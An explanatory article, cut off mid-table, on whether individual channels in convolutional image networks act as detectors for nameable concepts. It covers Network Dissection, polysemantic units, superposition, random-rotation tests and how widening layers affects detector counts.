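# Whether single units in convolutional networks encode recognisable concepts, and what happens to them as networks are widened

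## Units, width and what it means for a unit to encode a concept

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of number grids into another. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, the numbers that govern each step, over a large collection of labelled pictures until the last layer mostly gives the right label. Nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute, but researchers have found single components in them whose output rises for things people have words for. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues examined AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, in a version trained to tell kinds of places apart. They found one component that responded to lamps and another that responded to heads, although the training labels named only whole scenes.

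Researchers disagree about how far single units in convolutional networks encode recognisable concepts, and about what happens to those units in wider networks, which have more units in each layer. Experiments on width have given conflicting results, partly because researchers disagree about what to measure.

### From an image to channels

*Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a lecture from Stanford University's computer vision course, starts with a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three values (red, green, blue), so the input is a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers. A filter is a smaller block of weights, say 5 × 5 × 3. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number beneath it, and adds the products and a constant, the bias. The resulting number is large when the patch resembles the pattern in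 the weights. The layer then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The filter fits into 28 positions across and 28 down (32 − 5 + 1), which gives a 28 × 28 grid of values, the *activation map*.

A second filter with different weights produces a second map, and six filters produce six. Each map is one *channel* of the layer's output. A simple function, usually the ReLU, then replaces every negative value with zero. The next layer takes all six channels as input, so each of its filters is six channels deep. D2L's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of an online textbook, contains a small example with two input channels. The values in the top-left corner are 0, 1, 3, 4 in the first channel and 1, 2, 4, 5 in the second. The filter's weights are 0, 1, 2, 3 for the first channel and 1, 2, 3, 4 for the second. The first channel contributes 0 + 1 +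 6 + 12 = 19 and the second contributes 1 + 4 + 12 + 20 = 37, so the first value of the new map is their sum, 56.

In a convolutional layer, a *unit* means one channel. The same weights apply at every position, so a unit that responds to lamps responds to them anywhere in the picture, and its activation map shows roughly where the lamp is. Fully connected layers, which many networks have near the end, have no spatial grid, so each of their units, or neurons, gives one number for the whole image. In much of the literature, "neuron" refers to both kinds of unit.

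The *receptive field* of a value in a map is the area of the picture that can affect it, and it grows with depth. For filters K pixels wide that move one pixel at a time, it is 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide after L layers, so with 3 × 3 filters it is 3 pixels wide after one layer and 21 after ten. Networks enlarge it faster by moving the filter two pixels at a time, or by pooling, which often means keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. A first-layer unit's receptive field is too small for it to respond to a dog, so it can respond only to something like a scrap of fur. Li and colleagues show that first-layer filters often come to match edges and pairs of opposing colours. Deeper filters tend to match larger structures, such as eyes and letters, so the search for object detectors has concentrated on the last convolutional layers.

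### What changes when a layer is widened

The *width* of a layer is its number of units, and widening a convolutional layer means giving it more filters. A 5 × 5 filter on a colour image has 75 weights and one bias, so ten filters have 760 parameters and thirty have 2,280. Widening a layer doesn't change the size of each map or the receptive field, but each filter in the next layer must cover the extra channels. The computation in a layer grows with the number of input channels times the number of output channels, so tripling the width of every layer multiplies the computation in most of them by nine.

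Experimenters usually train the wider network from random weights instead of adding units to a trained one, so unit 13 in the wide network does not correspond to unit 13 in the narrow one. The claim that the narrow network's lamp unit survived widening can only mean that some unit in the wide network matches lamps about as well.

### Local and distributed coding

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes two ways of storing a concept. In a *local* representation, one computing element stands for one entity. In a *distributed* representation, a pattern of activity over many elements stands for an entity, and each element is involved in representing many entities.

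An example with two units and two concepts shows the difference between a local and a distributed code. In a local code, a dog gives the values (1, 0), a lamp gives (0, 1), and a picture with both gives (1, 1), so the first unit alone shows whether there is a dog. In a distributed code, a dog might give (1, 1) and a lamp (1, −1). The first unit then has the value 1 for either, and a researcher who watched only that unit could not tell which was there. The two units together still hold all the information, because half the sum of their values recovers the dog and half the difference recovers the lamp. A picture with both gives (2, 0), and both formulas return 1.

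A weighted combination of units is a *direction* in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. A single unit is the special case where the direction runs along one axis. According to D2L, when a layer can detect edges, it may be only that some direction in channel space corresponds to edges, and no single channel is the edge detector.

There are reasons to expect either kind of code. Hinton and colleagues stress that distributed patterns generalise without extra machinery. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions adjusts connections that gorillas share, so its expectations about gorillas shift too. The ReLU, however, favours a local code. It acts on each unit separately, which gives the unit axes a special status, and it leaves the local code above unchanged but damages the distributed one. The lamp's (1, −1)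 becomes (1, 0), and a picture with a lamp and a dog, at (2, 0), then looks the same as one with a very bright lamp. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call axes with this status a *privileged basis* and include the units of convolutional networks as an example. They add that a privileged basis only encourages concepts to line up with units, and that concepts often do not.

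### Polysemantic units and superposition

A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images optimised to activate the unit contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the unit is not responding to a shape shared by all three.

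It can be hard to tell whether a unit encodes one general concept or a mixture of several. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe one unit that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, and class both as generalisations of a concept. A stricter reader might call the second one mixed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, count a neuron as polysemantic only if it responds strongly to both concepts and changing its activation changes the model's behaviour for both.

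*Superposition* is one explanation of such units. Elhage and colleagues define it as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is, roughly, a property of the input such as a curve or a dog's snout. A layer has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has units, so some of the features' directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more exact definition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other feature's direction in the set, and a single decoding procedure must recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance.

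Their smallest example puts two concepts on one unit. Suppose a dog adds 1 to the unit's value and a lamp subtracts 1. A decoder that reads positive values as "dog" and negative values as "lamp" is right whenever at most one of them is present. It fails when both are present, because they cancel to zero, the same value as when neither is. If each concept independently appears in 5% of pictures, both appear in one picture in 400, and the decoder accounts for about 95% of the variation in each concept. A purely linear decoder, which can only rescale the unit's value and add a constant, accounts for at most half. Representing two concepts this way therefore depends on the concepts being rare and on a non-linear step such as the ReLU.

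Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a model to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the model stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and nobody knows how many features a real image classifier holds.

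Polysemantic units do not prove superposition. In the distributed code for dogs and lamps, both units respond to both concepts, even though there are two units for two concepts and the directions are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues show this by rotating a clean code by 45 degrees, which makes every unit mixed without losing information or making any two directions overlap. Besides such rotated codes, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, mentions features that do not correspond to directions and representations composed without separate features. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and cite work in which mixed units arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features.

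According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), a network with more features than neurons cannot have one neuron per feature. If this is why units are mixed, widening the network could reduce the mixing, but there is no such reason to expect a reduction if the mixing has another cause.

### Finding out what a unit responds to

Researchers investigate a unit in four main ways. They can collect its top images, the pictures in a large dataset that activate it most strongly, and look for what these have in common. In feature visualisation, they start from noise and use an optimiser to change the pixels until the unit responds strongly, so whatever appears in the picture is there because it raised the activation. They can also compare the areas where the unit is most active with regions that people have outlined and labelled, and call the unit a *detector* if the overlap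 with some concept passes a threshold. In ablation, they set the unit's output to zero and measure what the network can no longer do.

The first three concern what activates the unit, and only the last concerns what the network uses it for. A unit can therefore pass every test of its responses as a lamp detector and still matter little for classifying bedrooms.

### Number, share and clarity

One layer can be "more interpretable" than another in at least three ways. It can have detectors for a larger *number* of concepts, a larger *share* of its units can be detectors, or its average unit can have greater *clarity*, meaning that people can more easily tell what the unit responds to.

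In a hypothetical example, a layer of 256 units contains 64 detectors, each for a different concept. Researchers train a version with 768 units and find 96 detectors, again each for a different concept.

| | Narrow layer | Wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 256 | 768 |
| Concepts with a detector | 64 | 96 |
| Share of units that are detectors | 25% | 12.5% |

The wide layer has 50% more detectors than the narrow one, but they make up half as large a share of its units. It is therefore more useful for compiling a long list of nameable parts, though a unit picked at random from it is less likely to be understandable. Some increase in detectors is expected simply because the wide layer has more units. If the new units had been as likely to become detectors as the old ones, it would have contained 192 detectors. Not all of those would have added a concept, since two units can both match lamps.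 Researchers therefore often count *unique detectors*, the different concepts with at least one matching unit.

Average clarity can also rise while the share of detectors falls. Suppose people see a unit's top images and then pick which of two new pictures also activates it, so guessing scores 50%. If they score 90% on detectors and 50% on all other units, the average is 60% for the narrow layer and 55% for the wide one, which has half the share of detectors. But if the other units in the wide layer are slightly less obscure and people score 60% on them, its average is about 64%, higher than the narrow layer's.

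These measures also rank real networks differently. When Zhou and colleagues compared five architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, but VGG had the highest ratio of unique detectors to units. They chose the number of unique detectors as their measure, arguing that it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts. That choice is defensible, but it favours wide layers.

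### Three possible outcomes of widening

If a concept has its own unit in a narrow network, one of three things can happen to it in a wider one. The concept may *persist*, meaning that some unit in the wider network matches it about as well. It may *disperse*, meaning that no single unit matches it but a direction across many units does. Or it may *vanish*, meaning that no unit or direction in that layer matches it, because the wider network has learned to do its task without forming the concept there.

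A concept that is spread across many units can seem to have disappeared. Suppose a lamp used to change one unit by 1 and now changes each of 100 units by 0.1. The total signal is as strong as before, since 100 × 0.1² = 1, and the right weighted sum of the units reads it out just as well. But the images that activate each unit most may not contain lamps, because stronger influences will dominate each unit, and ablating any one of the 100 removes only 1% of the signal. An experiment that examines units one at a time would therefore miss the lamp signal, which could be found only by searching over combinations of units.

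Widening may also affect concepts in the same layer differently. Even if every old detector persists, the share of units that are detectors and the average clarity still depend on what the added units do.

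## The first object detectors and the objection from random directions

The first studies in this line of research did not vary network width. They mostly examined what single channels respond to in AlexNet or a close relative of it. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 channels.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made the single channel a natural thing to study. They trained a modified AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and found the nine strongest activations for each of a random selection of channels. For each activation, they set every other value in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, down to the pixels. The result looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the parts that drove the channel stand out. Second-layer fragments showed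 corners and edges, third-layer ones textures such as mesh, fourth-layer ones dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer ones whole objects such as keyboards. The reconstructions also showed that one fifth-layer channel was responding to background grass in nine photographs that otherwise seemed to have little in common.

Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across a photograph of a dog and found that the most active fifth-layer channel became less active when the square covered the dog's face. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the network's classification depended most on the wheel. They did not report how many channels had a clear subject, and they relied on their own interpretation of the pictures. The 2018 review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* calls this kind of subjective inspection a major limitation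 of visualisation research in general.

### Objects in a network that learned scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture by asking outsiders to interpret their units. One network had learned ImageNet's categories, and its top prediction was correct 57.4% of the time. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as offices and restaurants, and its top prediction was correct 50.0% of the time.

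They first checked whether the scene network relied on objects. They took photographs in which people had outlined the objects and deleted one outlined region at a time, each time choosing the region whose removal lowered the score for the correct scene least, until the network got the scene wrong. What remained was roughly the minimum needed for a correct classification. It included the bed in 87% of bedrooms but a wall in only 28%, and a bookcase in 96% of bookstores.

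Zhou and colleagues next measured which part of a picture each unit responded to. The theoretical receptive field is an upper limit, and a unit may depend on much less of the picture. They ran 200,000 photographs through both networks and kept the ones that activated a given unit most. They made about 5,000 copies of each, covered a different spot in each copy with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. A large change meant that the unit depended on that spot. They then centred the resulting maps on the unit's most active position and averaged them. In the fifth layer of the scene network, the measured field was 72 pixels wide on average, compared with a theoretical 195, so it covered about 14% of the theoretical area.

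Zhou and colleagues used these measurements to cut out the region of each image that activated a unit. They showed the top 60 cut-outs for each unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To submit an answer, a worker also had to reject three planted images to which the unit responded very weakly. A unit's *precision* is the share of images that fitted the theme. Unit 13 in the fifth layer was labelled "lamps" with a precision of 84%, and unit 112 was labelled "pool table" with 70%. Zhou and colleagues set a threshold of 75%, and around 60% of the units in each layer met it.

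Object labels became more common in deeper layers. The table below gives the scene network's receptive-field widths in pixels, measured after pooling in layers 1, 2 and 5. The table's label counts come from Zhou, Bau and colleagues, who in 2017 revisited human descriptions of the same units and kept only those that raters accepted as valid.

| Convolutional layer | Channels | Theoretical field | Measured field | Channels with an object label |
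|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 19 | 18 | 2 (2%) |
| 2 | 256 | 67 | 37 | 22 (9%) |
| 3 | 384 | 99 | 52 | 109 (28%) |
| 4 | 384 | 131 | 60 | 127 (33%) |
| 5 | 256 | 195 | 72 | 114 (45%) |

Colour labels, by contrast, fell from 36 of the 96 channels in the first layer to 12 of the 256 in the fifth. The fourth layer has more object channels than the fifth, but they make up a smaller share of its channels because it is wider.

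Other counts of object detectors in the fifth layer are higher. The 2014 paper mentions 115 channels that did not detect objects, which leaves 141 that did, and Zhou's slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give 151. The extra check in 2017 may explain some of the gap. The line between objects and the other groups is also unclear, since the 2014 list of objects includes sand, streets and swimming pools. The slides give only 59 of 256 for the ImageNet network, so by Zhou's count the network trained on scenes had more than two and a half times as many object detectors as the one trained on objects.

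### Why scene labels produce object detectors

Zhou and colleagues explain this by the loose arrangement of scenes. A bedroom is identified by objects such as a bed, a side table and perhaps a lamp, which can stand almost anywhere, so a network that has to recognise bedrooms does well to detect each object separately. The parts of an object have a much more fixed arrangement. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth, but a network could divide it into different pieces that have no names and recognise it just as well. There is therefore less reason to expect units that match words in a network trained on objects. In the terms of Hinton and colleagues, an object detector is a local code for the object and part of a distributed code for scenes, because the same lamp unit can help to represent many kinds of room.

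The researchers also tested whether the number of units detecting an object was more closely related to how common the object was or to how useful it was for identifying scenes. They used 8,220 photographs from the SUN database, in which people had labelled the objects. The correlation between how often an object appeared and the number of fifth-layer units that detected it was 0.54. The correlation rose to 0.84 when they instead counted the scene categories for which each object was the best single clue. Taken separately, usefulness accounts for about 71% of the variation in unit counts and frequency for about 29%. This is one trained network, and the researchers matched the workers' labels to the database's categories by hand, but the gap is large. The network trained on ImageNet, which has many animal categories, fits the same pattern, as 15 of its 256 fifth-layer units detected dogs.

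Several units often detected the same kind of object. In the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people at different scales or doing different things, and six each detected a particular type of lamp. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 115 units not matched to an object may not have finished training, or that they represent textures and parts that the network uses alongside objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also reports many units that detect nameable concepts in models newer than AlexNet, including some models trained without labels.

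But the labelling method uses only 60 of 200,000 images, and a person who has to name a common theme will usually come up with one. When Zhou and colleagues compared their detectors' active regions with outlined objects in the SUN photographs, the two matched much less closely than the precision figures suggest. The overlap divided by the combined area was 24.6% for the bed detector and 4.2% for the wardrobe detector. Some of this shortfall is expected if a unit detects only one type of wardrobe. Still, a unit's top images don't show how it responds to the rest of the data, so later researchers measured selectivity over all of its responses.

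### Random combinations of units

The workers labelled only single units, so the study did not compare them with other directions in the same layer. A year earlier, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had reported that other directions look just as meaningful. That finding is in the first half of the paper, which is better known for its second half, on adversarial examples. These are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them.

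Write φ(x) for the list of activations that a layer produces for an image x. To find the top images for unit i, a researcher looks for the images with the largest value of

⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and the products added. This is just the activation of unit i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a vector v of random weights and looked for the images with the largest value of

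⟨φ(x), v⟩.

If three units have activations 2, 0 and 1, and their random weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8, the image scores 1.0 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.8. Every unit in the layer can contribute to the score, and training did not favour this mixture.

Szegedy and colleagues tried this on two networks, using images that the networks had not trained on. The first was a convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which they described as sharing a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left, and those for another were 3s and 2s with a round stroke at the upper right. The second network was AlexNet, tested on photographs from ImageNet's validation set, and its top images also looked meaningful for both single units and random directions. They concluded that the information lies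 in the space of activations as a whole, and that the unit axes are no better than random ones for inspecting it.

The researchers judged all of this by eye. For the digits, the evidence is four rows of images for units and four for random directions, with captions they wrote themselves. They gave no score and didn't say how many directions failed to look coherent. The captions also show that a viewer can accept loosely related images as coherent. One unit is "sensitive to upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction has a similar either-or caption. Digits are also an easy case, since any handful of similar-looking digits will share some stroke.

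Even a layer whose units each respond to a single concept could produce this result. In the local code for dogs and lamps, a dog is (1, 0) and a lamp is (0, 1). If no picture contains both, every dog scores 0.8 in the direction (0.8, 0.6) and every lamp scores 0.6. The top images are then all dogs, and an observer would call the direction a dog detector, although it responds to lamps three quarters as strongly. The dog unit's top images are also all dogs, but it doesn't respond to lamps at all. Szegedy and colleagues note that their analysis covers only a subset of the inputs and does not explain the behaviour on the rest.

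The kind of layer may matter too. The objection from random directions concerns units in the last feature layer, which in AlexNet is fully connected, while the object detectors of Zhou and colleagues are convolutional channels. According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), hidden units in fully connected layers tend to respond to several different concepts, and an image optimised for one such unit showed a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. If single units in a layer already mix concepts, random combinations of them could easily look no worse, and we could infer little from that about convolutional channels.

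### What the objection implies and how to test it

If Szegedy and colleagues are right about convolutional channels as well, unit 13 still responds to lamps, but so many other directions respond to something nameable that this is no reason to look at units in particular. Most of Zhou and colleagues' findings would still hold, since the increase in object detectors with depth, the difference between the two networks and the correlation with usefulness could all be facts about what the layer as a whole represents. The claim that individual units are dedicated to individual objects would have to be dropped.

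Counting detectors would also be pointless for studying width. If a random direction is as likely to be nameable as a unit, a researcher can draw 768 random directions in a 256-channel layer and, without training anything, find about as many detectors as among 768 units of the same quality. A wide layer might then have more detectors than a narrow one only because the researcher examined more directions.

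Szegedy and colleagues point to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Rotating the whole embedding space leaves the relations between words intact, so individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything. In image classifiers, however, the ReLU favours the unit axes, which is a reason to expect that single units are meaningful.

A fair test must judge units and random directions by the same standard, which rules out captions written by someone who knows which is which. It needs many random directions, all of them counted, and should use responses to a whole dataset instead of the top few images. It should also preserve the information in the layer, which rotating the entire activation space does, because a matching change in the next layer can undo the rotation exactly. The rotated layer should have about as many detectors as the original if nameable directions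 are everywhere in the space, and fewer if training has aligned concepts with units.

When Bau and colleagues ran this test in 2017, they took the objection as their default assumption, but the number fell sharply. Bau said at the time that the result contradicted prevailing wisdom. Szegedy and colleagues may still have judged their pictures correctly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than units do. Its illustrations of such directions are hand-picked, and it gives no figure for either rate.

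## Network Dissection: scoring every unit against labelled images

To compare units with random directions fairly, Bau and colleagues needed a score that a computer could calculate for both. Their method, Network Dissection, treats each convolutional unit as a crude tool for outlining one kind of thing in photographs and measures how well its outlines match outlines drawn by people. It works on a trained network without training it further.

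### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues merged five existing image collections into one, called Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset). It has labels for 1,197 concepts in six categories. People had labelled every region of most of the images, down to the pixel. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and a program gave each pixel one of eleven colour names.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
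|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The concepts in the table add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.

A pixel can have several labels. If it lies on the left front leg of a black cat, it counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and dropped any label with fewer than ten images.

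### From activation map to score

Bau and colleagues first set a cutoff for each unit. They ran all the Broden images through the network, collected every value in the unit's activation maps, and chose the cutoff that only 0.5% of the values exceed. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5, a map has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, so 1,000 images give 169,000 values, of which 845 are above the cutoff. That averages less than one position per image, although most of the 845 will be in images that contain whatever the unit responds to. Since every unit has its own cutoff, units with generally weak outputs are not at a disadvantage.

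A 13 × 13 map is much coarser than an outline drawn by hand. The researchers therefore enlarged each map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the missing values with weighted averages of their neighbours. The pixels at or above the cutoff form the unit's *mask*. They then compared the mask with the labelled regions for each concept, using *intersection over union* (IoU):

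IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here Mₖ(x) is the mask of unit k in image x, L_c(x) is the region labelled as concept c, and the bars mean the number of pixels. The sums include only images with labels in the concept's category, because an image labelled only for texture cannot be used to check whether a unit detects lamps.

Suppose the unit's mask covers half of a large lamp and some of the wall in one image, marks something that isn't a lamp in a second, and misses a small lamp altogether in a third.

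| Image | Pixels in mask | Pixels in lamp | Overlap | Combined area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The IoU is 30/100 = 0.30. The formula adds up the pixels before dividing, so large regions count for more than small ones.

Bau and colleagues labelled each unit with the concept that had the highest IoU and called the unit a detector if that IoU was above 0.04. They then counted the distinct concepts detected by the layer's units.

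A threshold of 0.04 requires little overlap. If the mask and the lamps cover equal areas, they need to share only 7.7% of that area to reach it, so more than nine tenths of the unit's strongest responses can fall outside lamps. The threshold is still far above chance, since a mask scattered at random over 0.5% of all pixels scores about 0.003 for a concept that covers 1% of them. The small mask also limits the scores for large things. A concept that covers 5% of the pixels cannot score much above 0.1 even if the whole mask lies inside it. The examples that Bau and colleagues selected for their project page range from 0.058 to 0.293. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

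### Comparison with human descriptions

The researchers checked the automatic labels on the scene-trained AlexNet whose units people had already described. Raters had accepted a human description for 194 of the 256 units in conv5. For each of these units, raters then saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of them. The phrases were a random mixture of human descriptions and automatic labels, and the raters did not know which was which, according to the longer version of the study by Zhou and colleagues.

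| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71% figure applies only to the 194 units that people could describe, so it corresponds to about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. The automatic labels did best on high-level concepts. In conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 96% of the human descriptions for those texture units. In conv1, Broden's colours and textures gave good labels for only a minority of units. Some of the disagreement was about what to call a pattern. For example, people described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", while its automatic label was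 "crosswalk".

### Rotating the layer

Bau and colleagues used this score to test Szegedy and colleagues' claim that units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. They replaced the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on the Places205 scene collection with 256 random combinations of those channels.

A random orthogonal matrix Q rotates the space of the layer's activations f(x) without changing any lengths or angles. Each channel of the rotated layer, Qf(x), is a weighted sum of all 256 original channels. The squared weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size and no single original channel dominates.

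Multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ reverses the rotation. If g is the rest of the network, the original output is g(f(x)). A network that computes g(Qᵀr) from r = Qf(x) gives exactly the same output for every image.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Both versions had 256 channels, and the researchers matched each channel to the best of the same 1,197 concepts, so the gap cannot come from one version having more chances of a lucky match. This is strong evidence that concepts are not equally easy to find in every direction, at least in this layer.

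Bau and colleagues also tried smaller rotations, written Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). A rotation in 256 dimensions turns many separate planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α multiplies each angle by α, so Q^0.5 turns every plane half as far. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew. If the concepts' directions were unrelated to the unit axes, a small turn would be as likely to create detectors as to destroy them.

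Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 (a larger set of scene categories) and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both networks, but it dropped more in the Places365 network, which had more to begin with.

They also tested whether a network can learn from a rotated layer. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5, reset the three fully connected layers to random weights, and retrained those layers. Retraining raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original channels and to 51.7% with rotated ones. This similarity would be expected, because a fully connected layer first takes weighted sums of its inputs and can absorb the rotation into its weights. The result confirms that a network can classify scenes about as well whether or not its channels match concepts.

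*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that networks' representations are not rotation invariant and that an arbitrary basis cannot replace the neurons. Both findings can hold if it matters where the rotation is applied. Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations after the ReLU, where later weights can reverse the change. A rotation before a ReLU changes which values the ReLU sets to zero, and later layers cannot recover those values.

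After the rotation, the layer had a fifth as many unique detectors as before, so some random directions do match concepts. Zhou and colleagues also show why people who look only at top images may miss the difference between random directions and single units. In the rotated layer, the highlighted patches for the best "head" direction look highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single unit.

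The comparison is only with random directions, so it does not show whether a combination of units chosen to match a particular concept would do better than any single unit. Later experiments on concepts spread over several channels examined this question.

### Why the unit axes could be special

The most likely reason that training aligns concepts with individual units is that the network applies a non-linear function, such as ReLU, to each unit separately.

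Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested this with two versions of tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The ordinary version acts on each unit by itself and turns (x₁, x₂) into (tanh x₁, tanh x₂). The other version changes the length of the whole list of activations but not its direction:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

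where ‖x‖ is the length. For activations of (2, 0), which lie along one unit's axis, both versions give (0.96, 0). The activations (1.41, 1.41) have the same length but lie halfway between the two axes. Ordinary tanh turns them into (0.89, 0.89), which has a length of 1.26, whereas the other version gives (0.68, 0.68), with a length of 0.96 as before. Ordinary tanh therefore treats a direction differently depending on its angle to the unit axes, and training can take advantage of that. The alternative treats all directions alike.

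Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, that differed only in this function. The activations tended to gather in separate clusters around the special directions with ordinary tanh, but remained spread out continuously with the symmetric version. Bird found the same contrast with variants of the leaky ReLU, a function that shrinks negative values instead of removing them.

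An earlier experiment, in Bird's *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), used activation functions that acted along directions other than the unit axes. One network had 24 units and 48 such directions. Bird swept a narrow cone around the activation space and measured the share of images whose activations fell inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the function's directions rather than the unit axes. The untrained network had no such clusters.

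The experiment moved the cause and the effect moved with it, which is better evidence than a correlation. But the networks were small and trained to reconstruct simple images, and Bird removed other influences, such as normalisation, that might also favour certain axes. Nobody has shown in this way that the ReLU produced AlexNet's lamp and dog detectors. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) goes further and argues that individual neurons are an artefact of the functions designers choose, not an intrinsic property of a network.

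Ordinary image models provide some indirect evidence. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that units which are often active together with others tend to be less interpretable, as one would expect if interpretable units come from codes that lie along the axes. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), researchers trained copies of ResNet20, a small image classifier, from different random weights and compared them unit by unit. Rotating one copy away from its own axes gradually worsened the match. Similar training therefore seems to favour similar axes, but the agreement is only partial, because *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* reports large differences between the bases of separately trained networks.

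### What changes the number of detectors

Bau and colleagues used the number of unique detectors to compare layers, architectures and training methods. In AlexNet, the automatic labels shifted from colours and textures in early layers to objects and parts in later ones, as the human labels had. Zhou and colleagues found that VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet also had more object and scene detectors in their later layers.

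ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable, but the last layers also differ in width, with 256 channels in AlexNet, 512 in VGG, 1,024 in GoogLeNet and 2,048 in ResNet. Width alone does not explain the ranking, because VGG is ahead of GoogLeNet with half as many channels. These architectures differ in too many ways to separate the effects of depth and width. The same researchers' experiment with a widened AlexNet is a better guide to those effects.

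The advantage of scene training over ImageNet also held for the automatic labels, and Places365 produced more unique detectors than Places205.

Self-supervised networks learn from tasks built from the images themselves, without human labels. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 such networks, with tasks that included adding colour to grey images, solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures, and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained on labelled images. Their detectors often reflected the task. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, because its input images were all grey, and the sound network had some detectors for people and cars, which make recognisable noises. However, many object detectors emerged in a network that Zhou and colleagues trained to write captions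 for photographs, so labels for single objects or scenes are not essential.

To test the details of training, Bau and colleagues made several versions of the AlexNet trained on Places205.

| Version | Accuracy | Detectors in conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats from different random weights | About 50.0% | Similar numbers each time |
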